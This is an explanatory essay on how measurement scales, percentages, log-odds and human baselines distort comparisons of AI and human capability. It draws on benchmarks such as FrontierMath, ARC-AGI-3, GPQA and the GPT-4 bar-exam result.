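# Scales for Comparing AI and Human Capability, and How Percentages Mislead

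## What a scale must do before it can compare AI with people

Comparisons of artificial intelligence (AI) with people are usually numerical. A research group gives an AI system and some people the same questions, game or piece of work, and reports both results. Researchers call the people's result the human baseline. Such results lead to claims that AI is 57% of the way to human-level general intelligence, that a new system is twice as capable as the last, or that the gap between machines and experts has closed. Some of these claims require only that a higher number means better performance. Others also require the distances between the numbers, or their ratios, to be meaningful.

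Suppose one speech transcription system gets 98% of words right and another gets 99%. They are almost equally accurate if we compare the words they get right (98 against 99 in every hundred), but the first makes twice as many mistakes (2 against 1). Both comparisons are correct, but we can't tell from them how much better the second system is at transcription. Someone who wants the gist of a meeting will hardly notice the difference, while an editor who has to fix every mistake by hand will have half as much to fix with the second system.

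### Order, distance and ratio

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation, such as the loudness of a tone, and its 19 members still disagreed in 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, traced the deadlock to the meaning of the word "measurement". On Stevens's account, measuring means assigning numbers to things by a rule, and different rules produce different kinds of scale. One can identify the kind of scale by asking which changes to the numbers would preserve the information they carry.

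An ordinal scale records only order. In the classic example, mineral hardness, a harder mineral gets a higher number, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. An ordinal scale therefore remains valid under any order-preserving transformation, which keeps the ranking but may stretch or shrink the gaps. Squaring positive numbers is one such transformation. Suppose three systems score 10, 40 and 60, so the lower gap is 30 and the upper gap is 20. Squaring the scores gives 100, 1,600 and 3,600, with gaps of 1,500 and 2,000. The order is the same, but the upper gap is now larger. If the scores are only ordinal, both versions are equally valid, so the question of which gap is larger has no answer.

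On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Multiplying every value by a positive constant and adding another constant, x′ = ax + b, preserves comparisons of differences. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such transformation. Warming from 20 °C to 30 °C is half as much as warming from 100 °C to 120 °C, and in Fahrenheit the same two steps are 18 and 36 degrees. Ratios are not preserved, since 20 is twice 10, but 20 °C and 10 °C are 68 °F and 50 °F.

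A ratio scale adds a true zero, so the only change that keeps ratios intact is multiplication by a constant, x′ = ax, as when inches are converted to centimeters. The Kelvin scale measures temperature from absolute zero. 20°C and 10°C are about 293 and 283 kelvins, so the warmer temperature is about 3.5% higher. Any claim that one thing is "twice" another needs a ratio scale.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sorted common AI measurements by Stevens's types, and the last column below follows that sorting.

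| Scale | Harmless changes | Statements that survive | Everyday case | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | "A is ahead of B" | Hardness of minerals | Place on a leaderboard |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | "A leads B by twice as much as C leads D" | Degrees Celsius | A statistical ability score, hypothetically |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | "A is twice B" | Kelvins, length | Training time, energy use, number of parameters |

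The AI quantities in the bottom row are ratio scales of inputs and size. People agree that one training run can use twice the energy of another, but they disagree about how to measure the capability it produces. Perrier's paper proposes a research program and reports no measurements of its own, but it raises a difficulty that applies even to the ordinal row. A ranking requires that any two systems be comparable, and that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. AI systems are often better at some tasks and worse at others, so a single ranking may not exist. Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, gives an example from FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems in tiers of difficulty. One model solved roughly 40% of the lower tiers and 20% of the top one, while another solved 60% and 5%. Whether the first or the second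 model is better at mathematics depends on how much the top tier should count.

Ordinal scores do support one kind of comparison between gaps. If people score 90 on a test and an AI system moves from 40 to 60 on the same test, the gap has narrowed under every order-preserving transformation of the scores, because the range from 60 to 90 lies within the range from 40 to 90. The gap shrinks by two-fifths, from 50 to 30, when measured in this test's points, but that proportion need not hold on any other scale.

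### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

Percentages are limited to the range from 0 to 100, so a system at 95% cannot gain another ten points however much it improves. Statisticians therefore often restate a percentage as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 50% gives odds of 1, 90% gives 9, and 99% gives 99. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0, 2.2 and 4.6 for those three rates. They have no upper or lower limit, and adding one to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7 anywhere on the scale.

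The logistic curve turns log-odds, x, back into a probability, p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The curve of success rate against log-odds is a flattened S. Log-odds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to success rates of about 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so each further step of 1 adds fewer percentage points.

Item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardized tests, relies on this curve. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who got what right. In its simplest form, success depends on ability minus difficulty:

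P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

In this model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty, so the chance of success is 50% when the two are equal. When two test-takers face the same question, subtracting one's log-odds from the other's cancels the difficulty and leaves the difference in their abilities. As long as the model fits the data, log-odds therefore give an interval scale of ability at answering questions of that sort. The model often does not fit, because some questions separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others. Statisticians then multiply the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope for each question, so the gap in log-odds produced by a given gap in ability depends on the question's slope.

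Suppose a group of people and an AI system take two tests. On test A, the people score 90% and the AI scores 50%. On test B, the people score 99% and the AI scores 85%.

| How one states the gap | Test A | Test B | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 | 14 | A |
| People's correct answers ÷ AI's | 1.8 | 1.16 | A |
| AI's errors ÷ people's | 5 | 15 | B |
| People's odds ÷ AI's (odds ratio) | 9 | about 17.5 | B |
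| Difference in log-odds | 2.20 | 2.86 | B |

On test A, the odds are 9 for people and 1 for the AI, a ratio of 9. On test B, they are 99 and about 5.7, a ratio of 17.5. The arithmetic is correct in every row, yet the AI is much closer to people on test B in percentage points and much farther from them in odds.

Odds do not show the real gap any more than percentage points do, because the result depends on the curve chosen. Item response models can also use the cumulative curve of the normal (bell-shaped) distribution in place of the logistic curve. The two curves look much alike over the middle of the range, but on the normal curve the gaps are almost equal, at 1.28 for test A and 1.29 for test B. Odds are also so sensitive near 100% that a one-point error in the human baseline can reverse which test shows the larger gap. If the true figure for people on test B were 98%, their odds would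 be 49, and the odds ratio would drop from 17.5 to about 8.6, just below that of test A.

### From the score to what people care about

Even if everyone agreed on the curve, the result would be a scale for answering test questions. Gregory Lewis, writing as a contractor for the research organization Forethought, has made the most thorough recent case against reading it as a scale of AI capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure can give a graph of AI progress a vertical axis on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement.

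The argument depends on two steps. The first goes from the measurement to the thing measured, for instance from a score of 6 out of 10 to skill at answering math questions. The second goes from the thing measured to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. In sprinting, both steps lose almost nothing. Someone who runs 100 meters in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional, apart from minor complications such as acceleration and stamina. In football, the first step works well, but speed is only a loose guide to footballing ability. A stopwatch accurately measures a player's running speed on a ratio scale, and faster players are better on average, but nobody thinks a player who runs 10% faster is 10% better at football.

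Rankings can still hold when the steps from score to capability are imprecise. Lewis says that if each step is a positive correlation, the higher scorer is probably the better one. That probability depends on how strong the correlations are, and it can be well below 100%. If both correlations were 0.8, with independent errors and normally distributed traits, the higher scorer in a random pair would be the more capable one about 72% of the time, and less often when the two scores are close.

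Comparing the sizes of gaps requires far more. For a 20-point gain to mean the same thing wherever it occurs, the steps from score to skill and from skill to what matters must both be close to laws of nature. Vaintrob shows how the first step can fail. FrontierMath had 300 problems, so a 20-point gain means 60 more problems solved. A new training method might have made the model better at mathematics across the board, or the model might have learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, so one has to look at the problems to tell which happened. For the second step, Lewis contrasts an autopilot with a system that makes scientific discoveries. An autopilot is useless until it is right in all but a tiny fraction of cases, so almost all its value comes with the last fraction of a percent. A system that made a real breakthrough in 1% of its attempts would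 already be transformative, and going from 1% to 50% might matter less than going from zero to 1%. Lewis makes the same objection to chess-style ratings, statistical capability indexes and measures of task length.

### A precedent from schools

Education researchers ran into this problem with children. American studies had found that the gap in reading scores between black and white pupils widened sharply in the first years of school, which seemed to point to something the schools were doing. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, the economists Bond and Lang (2012) asked how much of the widening came from the scale. They took scores from two large surveys and searched for the transformations that made the gap grow as much, or as little, as possible between kindergarten and third grade while keeping the children in the same order.

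In the first survey, of 11,414 children, the gap grew from 0.40 to 0.75 standard deviations (the usual unit for the spread of scores) on the published scale. It grew only from 0.46 to 0.51 under one rescaling, and from 0.11 to 0.75 under another. In the second survey, the gap grew from 0.25 to 0.61 on the published scale but shrank from 0.24 to 0.06 under one rescaling.

Bond and Lang concede that some of the scales they found by searching for extremes, which are flat for long stretches with sudden jumps, are probably implausible. They therefore also tried a more reasonable rule, choosing the scale on which early scores best predicted later ones. Under this rule, the gap in the first survey grew from 0.50 to 0.73, with all of the growth after first grade. The gap in the second survey shrank slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19, whereas it had more than doubled on the published scale.

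The direction of change could flip because both groups of children were moving up through different parts of the scale, so neither the early gap nor the late one contained the other. In the first survey, about 95% of the children entering kindergarten scored below the lowest third-grader, so the search could stretch one region and squeeze the other. The same problem arises when an AI system moves to a harder test with a new human baseline, or when comparing two developers whose systems are both improving, but not when an AI system catches up with a fixed human baseline on one unchanged test.

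In a second paper, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2013) proposed a remedy that ties test scores to an outcome with its own units. They replaced each score with the average number of years of education that children with that score went on to complete. In their invented example, scores of 10, 12 and 13 lead on average to 11, 11.3 and 12 years of education. Sally scores 12 and Billy 10; a year later Sally scores 13 and Billy 12. Billy has halved the gap in points, from two to one, but has fallen further behind in expected education, from 0.3 years to 0.7.

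On this scale, the reading gap stayed at roughly 0.7 years of education from kindergarten through seventh grade, and the math gap stayed close to a full year. A few measures of the children's socioeconomic background accounted for much of both gaps. These estimates include a correction for noise. Early tests predict later education poorly, so the method pulls young children's rescaled scores toward the average, and without the correction the gap again seemed to grow fast.

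Bond and Lang note that their scale has equal steps in years of education but may not have them in income. They compare it with temperature, which is an interval scale for energy but not for how pleasant the weather is. Penney (2017), in *Test Score Measurement and the Black-White Test Score Gap*, proposed a different solution, a way of normalizing scores that no order-preserving transformation can affect and that has interval properties under assumptions Penney considers fairly weak.

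For AI, the obvious outcomes would be earnings, working software or finished research. Converting scores to these outcomes would require data on AI systems, not people, because the same score may predict different practical performance in each. A person who does well on a law exam can usually do much else that lawyers do, because these abilities tend to go together in people. The researcher Greg Burnham, whom Vaintrob quotes, warns against counting on the same correlations in AI.

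### The case for a conventional scale

Stevens's rules would forbid much ordinary science if applied strictly, and Stevens, who recognized this, did not want them applied that way. Most psychological scales were ordinal and psychologists averaged them anyway, but he saw "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for this because it often led to fruitful results. Later statisticians were blunter, as the title of Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* suggests. Lewis agrees that averages of IQ scores usually give sensible answers. Common statistical methods work reasonably well on a moderately warped scale, and people often conclude only that one group did better than another.

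Temperature is a hopeful precedent, because people used thermometers long before thermodynamics explained what a degree was. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one that agree at two fixed points give slightly different readings in between, and at first no theory showed which was right. The readings were still useful, and physicists improved instruments and theory together until they had a scale that did not depend on any particular liquid. A defender of today's AI measures can argue that they are at a similar early stage, useful before the theory is settled. One reader of Lewis's essay on the forum LessWrong pointed to a correlation of 0.85 between two of the best-known measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the time horizon, which rates a system by the length of the tasks it can complete.

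That correlation is good evidence that the two measures rank systems in much the same way. It is weak evidence about the distances between systems, because two scales can correlate highly even when one is a warped version of the other. The whole numbers from 1 to 10, for example, correlate at 0.97 with their squares. Lewis accepts the evidence on ranking and allows that people can judge some gaps by eye. Most would say that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do, without having any unit of democracy. People can reject absurd scales of AI capability in the same way, such as the index raised to its 250th power. Doubts about the thermometer analogy remain, though. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed by small amounts, whereas over the same years the capability index has risen roughly in a straight line and the time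 horizon exponentially. Thermometer makers could also check their instruments against freezing and boiling water. AI has few fixed points of that kind, and benchmark designers tend to pick questions that separate current models, so the benchmarks change along with the capabilities they measure.

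## Percentage scores on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Developers most often report the result as the percentage that a system gets right:

score = 100 × (tasks done correctly) / (tasks in the test)

A benchmark task can be an arithmetic problem, a multiple-choice question or, on the Remote Labor Index, a whole freelance project. The score is a ratio scale when it is used to count tasks, since 80 correct answers are twice as many as 40, but twice the score doesn't mean twice the ability. The score also depends on which questions the designers chose, what score guessing would earn, how close the score is to the maximum and how many of the official answers are wrong.

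### What the score leaves out

Suppose a system solves 40 of 100 problems, and the designers then add 100 easy ones, all of which it solves. Its score rises to 70%, although the system hasn't changed. The choice of problems also affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. Its maker, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, publishes some of the games and keeps a harder set private. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, on the foundation's standard setup, the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

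The floor of a test is the score a system with no ability would be expected to get. On multiple-choice questions with four options it is 25%, and a system that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 55%. On a test of hard problems the floor is zero, and systems of very different ability can all score at or near it. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the benchmark in March 2026. The highest score was five times the lowest, but this does not mean that the best model was five times as able as the worst.

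A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer distinguishes between systems. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to November 2026, ten entries have the same score, 98.5%, on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series. Seven of those ten also have scores on ARC-AGI-3, which range from 35% to 100%.

Errors in the answer key can also keep scores below 100%. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, contain an error. Some of those errors are ambiguous wordings, so the share of plainly wrong keys is smaller. Suppose a test has a wrong key for 6% of its questions, and two systems really make mistakes on 1% and 4%. Their measured error rates will be about 7% and 10%, so the weaker system will appear to make 1.4 times as many mistakes as the stronger one, when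 it really makes four times as many. Wrong keys do little harm to comparisons while systems score 50%, but badly distort them once systems score 95%.

### Two gains of five points

A rise from 50% to 55% and a rise from 90% to 95% are the same size in percentage points but different sizes by every other common measure.

| Form | 50% to 55% | 90% to 95% | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 5 | How many more of every 100 such tasks get done? |
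| Relative gain | 10% | 5.6% | By what proportion does the number of finished tasks grow? |
| Cut in errors | 10% | 50% | How much less is there to repair or to suffer from? |
| Change in odds | × 1.22 | × 2.11 | How far has ability moved, if a logistic model fits? |

Percentage points are the right measure when each success is worth a fixed amount and failures do no harm, as when someone asks for a hundred slogans and throws the bad ones away. The relative gain measures the increase as a share of the earlier output. The cut in errors matters most to anyone who must fix each mistake, and by that measure the second gain is five times the first. In log-odds the two gains are 0.20 and 0.75, so the second is nearly four times as large. The log-odds comparison depends on the curve and is only approximate for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, because odds calculated from the average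 score differ from the average of the odds on each question.

Anyone announcing a result can make the same gain look large or small by reporting the change in successes or in errors. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the successes but removes only about 1% of the errors, the reverse of the step from 98% to 99% in the transcription example. A reader who has both original percentages can calculate whichever form they need.

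### Errors over many steps

Small error rates matter most when a task has many steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. For a task with 100 steps, a 99% success rate per step gives a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6%, chance of completing the task, while 99.9% per step gives about 90.5%. Raising the success rate per step by 0.9 percentage points therefore raises the success rate on the whole task by about 54 points.

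Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around and asked how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it drops to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, the usual threshold for time horizons, a system that is right 90% of the time per step can complete a task of about 7 steps. At 95% it manages about 14, at 99% about 69 and at 99.9% about 693. When accuracy is close to 100%, halving the error rate doubles the length, whereas going from 50% to 55% lengthens the task only from one step to 1.16. The formula also explains why progress can look slow on short-task scores but fast on task length. For the length to keep doubling from a start of 50% per step, step accuracy has to rise to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%, so the short-task score improves less with each doubling.

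All this assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and never corrected. Sinha and colleagues tested real models on a task simple enough to count the steps. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it gets a word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total. Because the researchers supply both the knowledge and the plan, the task tests only execution. They ran open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and did not let them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have stayed above 50% through turn 68.

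Accuracy per step was therefore not constant. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. Even when the history had no mistakes, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the conversation itself lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no mistakes, but they also got worse when it had some. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model becoming more likely to make errors after it has already made some. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and their accuracy stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

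So errors are not independent, at least in models that answer without reasoning. But self-conditioning can't explain the collapse within 15 turns, because a run that must be flawless fails at its first mistake, and later mistakes cannot lower its score. Self-conditioning harms performance on tasks where an early mistake could still have been repaired. Dependence between errors can even raise the completion rate. If 100 runs of 100 steps have an overall step accuracy of 99%, they contain 100 mistakes. About 37 runs finish without a mistake if the mistakes fall at random, compared with 99 if they all fall in one run.

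The third assumption, that mistakes stay uncorrected, makes the formula underestimate success in a lot of ordinary work. A programmer, for example, runs the code and fixes what breaks. If a check catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, a step accuracy of 99% effectively becomes 99.9%, and the chance of success on the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. But when Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their totals at each turn, some improved early on and then ran out of room for text, while others made arithmetic mistakes in the rechecking.

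Another test measured the longest sum that reasoning models could add up in a single turn while being right at least 80% of the time. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors at each step are independent, those lengths correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. These accuracies differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point, but GPT-5 can handle sums about 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro can.

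Adding numbers from a list is a narrow task, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing it well is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, which may have several right ways to proceed. They also read annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks for AI agents and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. Those percentages depend on their own reading, and it is often hard to tell which step of a messy task was wrong.

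### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing marking

The formula pⁿ had already come up in a dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected tasks on which scores stayed near the floor as models grew, then rose sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule often produced the jump. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. As accuracy per digit climbs from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues gave addition and multiplication problems to models of the GPT-3 family and found that, as model size increased, the share of exactly right answers jumped while the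 number of wrong pieces in each answer fell smoothly. They also examined the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives no partial credit. Finally, they produced similar jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

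Jason Wei (2023) replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want an exact answer, and that partial credit for a nearly correct sum is of little use. That seems right. Anyone dialing a phone number needs every digit, and for them the jump is real. But Schaeffer and colleagues have the stronger argument about prediction, because if a finer measure was rising all along, it could have been used to predict the jump.

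Later work showed that marking does not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their loss, meaning how badly they predict text in training. On several benchmarks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, and on some of them this threshold remained even with a continuous score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer himself and other colleagues, found that multiple-choice results are hard to forecast even from smooth measures, because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each of the wrong options.

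### When almost every attempt succeeds

All-or-nothing marking hides differences between systems that rarely succeed, and any success rate does the same for systems that rarely fail. Driving is an example. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, analyzed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). Waymo's rate is therefore 18% of the human rate, so the human rate is between five and six times Waymo's.

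Suppose, in round numbers, that people have four injury crashes per million miles and that a trip is five miles long. People complete 99.998% of trips without an injury crash, and Waymo completes 99.9996%, a difference of less than two thousandths of a percentage point. Both would almost certainly score 100% on a test of 1,000 trips, so the comparison needs millions of miles and counts crashes per mile.

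Waymo produced the figure itself and has an interest in it. Under its published method, Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and human crashes from police records in the places where it operates. It raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Other reasonable adjustments would change the ratio, but they would have to cut the human rate by more than four-fifths to close the gap. The human rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the ratio would be smaller if the comparison were with a sober, attentive driver. The result does not extend to deaths, because American drivers have a little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and 270 million miles is too short a distance to estimate such a rate well.

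### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a percentage

Some percentages do not count correct answers at all. In an ARC-AGI-3 game the player sees a grid of colored cells and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. For each level, *ARC-AGI-3* gives the formula

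S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, the median number among the people who finished that level. A level that the AI does not finish scores zero. With a baseline of 10 actions, ARC Prize explains, an AI that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

The printed formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual interface for such games, used the official scorer and gives a formula that matches this maximum: S = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

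The score for a game is the average of its level scores, each weighted by its level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game of five levels, the weights add up to 15, so an AI that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

One percentage therefore combines how far the AI got with how efficiently it played, so very different performances can get the same score. An AI that matches the human baseline on the first two of five levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%. So does one that completes all five with about 2.2 times as many actions as people need. Squaring preserves the order of two systems on each level, but it can reverse the order of their averages. Suppose there are two levels of equal weight. System A completes both with twice the baseline number of actions,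 and system B completes one at 90% of human efficiency and fails the other. Averaging the plain ratios puts A ahead by 50% to 45%, while averaging the squares puts B ahead by about 41% to 25%.

The foundation squares the ratio because a plain ratio would give half marks to a system that needs twice as many actions as a person, which it considers too generous. Critics thought the rule far too harsh. The forum user momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, accused the foundation of choosing its metric to secure high human scores and punish anything less, so that the result was "close to a binary metric." The arithmetic only partly supports this. The foundation stops a run when the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Any completed level therefore earns at least 4% under the squared rule and at least 20% under a plain ratio, so dropping the square could have multiplied a total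 by at most five. The best score in March 2026 would have risen from 0.5% to no more than about 2.5%.

A better objection is that the human and AI percentages measure different things. The foundation set "humans can solve 100%" beside AI scores below 1%, and The Decoder warned at the time, in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, that "machines and humans aren't measured on the same scale." The 100% means that at least two people finished each game, not that the average person would score 100% under the formula. In the data on the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimated from the same logs that the average tester would score 48%. That estimate is the appropriate comparison for an AI's score on the public games, and it still put people well ahead in March.

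In April 2026, ARC Prize changed its scoring but kept its claim that people can solve every game. The baseline had been the second-best player, but one lucky early choice could give that person a count no one else could match, so ARC Prize switched to the median player. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level no longer spoils the score for an otherwise excellent game. According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised the scores of both people and AI by about half a percentage point.

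The largest dispute was over the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. In July 2026 OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest moves instead of dropping them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported ARC Prize's response that a single setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair.

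The foundation had good reason to distrust special software. With a harness that Duke University researchers had built for these games, the model Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. OpenAI's two settings are a different matter, since they contain nothing about puzzles and the company uses them in its ordinary products. ARC Prize has since decided to publish results for both setups. The choice can even decide which system comes first:

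| System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 97.7% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapted setup to score 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the standard scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The 97.7% is from ARC Prize's results table, which does not name the setup, but it is presumably the adapted one, since Fable scored 79% on the standard one. Fable leads by almost nine points on the standard setup and trails by about two on the adapted one. The choice of setup also affects comparisons over time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra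 scored 99.9% in September, but on different setups. On the standard setup, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The test is saturated on the adapted setup. GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning settings, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup. In one of the adapted runs, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, but the total score can't reflect this lead because it is capped at 100%. The formula also doesn't include thinking time or money. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

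## Human level, percentiles, IQ and "percent of the way to AGI"

ARC Prize changed what 100% means on ARC-AGI-3 when it switched its baseline from the second-best player to the median one. Any claim that an AI system has reached "human level" also depends on who took the test, how hard they tried and which questions they answered.

### Whose level is "human level"?

GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has at least two human levels. *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) reports that people who held or were working toward a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. People with similar training in other fields got 34% right, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. A system that scores 50% falls between the two groups.

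Rein and colleagues also published a harder subset, GPQA Diamond, on which their experts had scored about 81%. That figure was too high, because the researchers had chosen the questions partly because the experts had answered them correctly. New experts whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored about 70%. OpenAI's model o1 scored about 77%, which was worse than human experts by the old baseline but better by the new one.

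Test scores also depend on effort. Gneezy and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, gave a 25-question mathematics test to high school students in the United States and Shanghai. Just before the test, they gave some students $25 and said they would take back a dollar for every question missed. Scores rose substantially in the United States but not in Shanghai. The students had no time to study, so the Americans must have tried harder. The researchers estimated that with full effort the United States would have placed 19th instead of 36th in the 2012 international rankings. AI scores have a similar weakness, since GPT-6 Astra's results on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

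Many published human baselines are poor. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and colleagues for the most common faults: researchers test a few people who happen to be available, give people and models different questions, and don't report how uncertain the human figure is. That uncertainty can be large. If ten people average 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the true average for such people could easily be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

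One remedy is better reporting. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, developers state how they recruited the human test-takers, how many there were, what qualifications they had, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline explain why.

### Percentiles and the bar exam

A percentile is the percentage of a reference group that a test-taker outscores. It depends only on rank within that group, so rescaling the test's points doesn't affect it as long as the scores stay in the same order. Using a different reference group can change it substantially.

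The best-known case dates from March 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, pointed out that this ranking matched estimates for people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July and were trying again, so they were weaker than the usual candidates. Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups:

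| Reference group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | |
| July test-takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The bottom row compares it with newly qualified lawyers, among whom it was slightly below average overall and far below average on the essays. Martínez also doubted the essay marks themselves because of how the graders produced them.

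Percentiles also compress differences at the top of the range. Moving from the 50th to the 51st percentile means passing 1% of the group, and so does moving from the 99th to the 100th, although the top 1% may range from good students to the best in the world. Percentiles can't distinguish between levels above the best person, because a system slightly better than everyone and one vastly better both outscore 100% of people.

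### IQ is a rank in another form

IQ began as a ratio. Psychologists divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like an average fifteen-year-old had an IQ of 150. Modern tests have dropped this method, which makes little sense for adults. Their publishers test a large sample of people, rank them within each age group and convert the ranks into scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 115 outranks about 84% of people of the same age, and someone with an IQ of 130 outranks about 98%.

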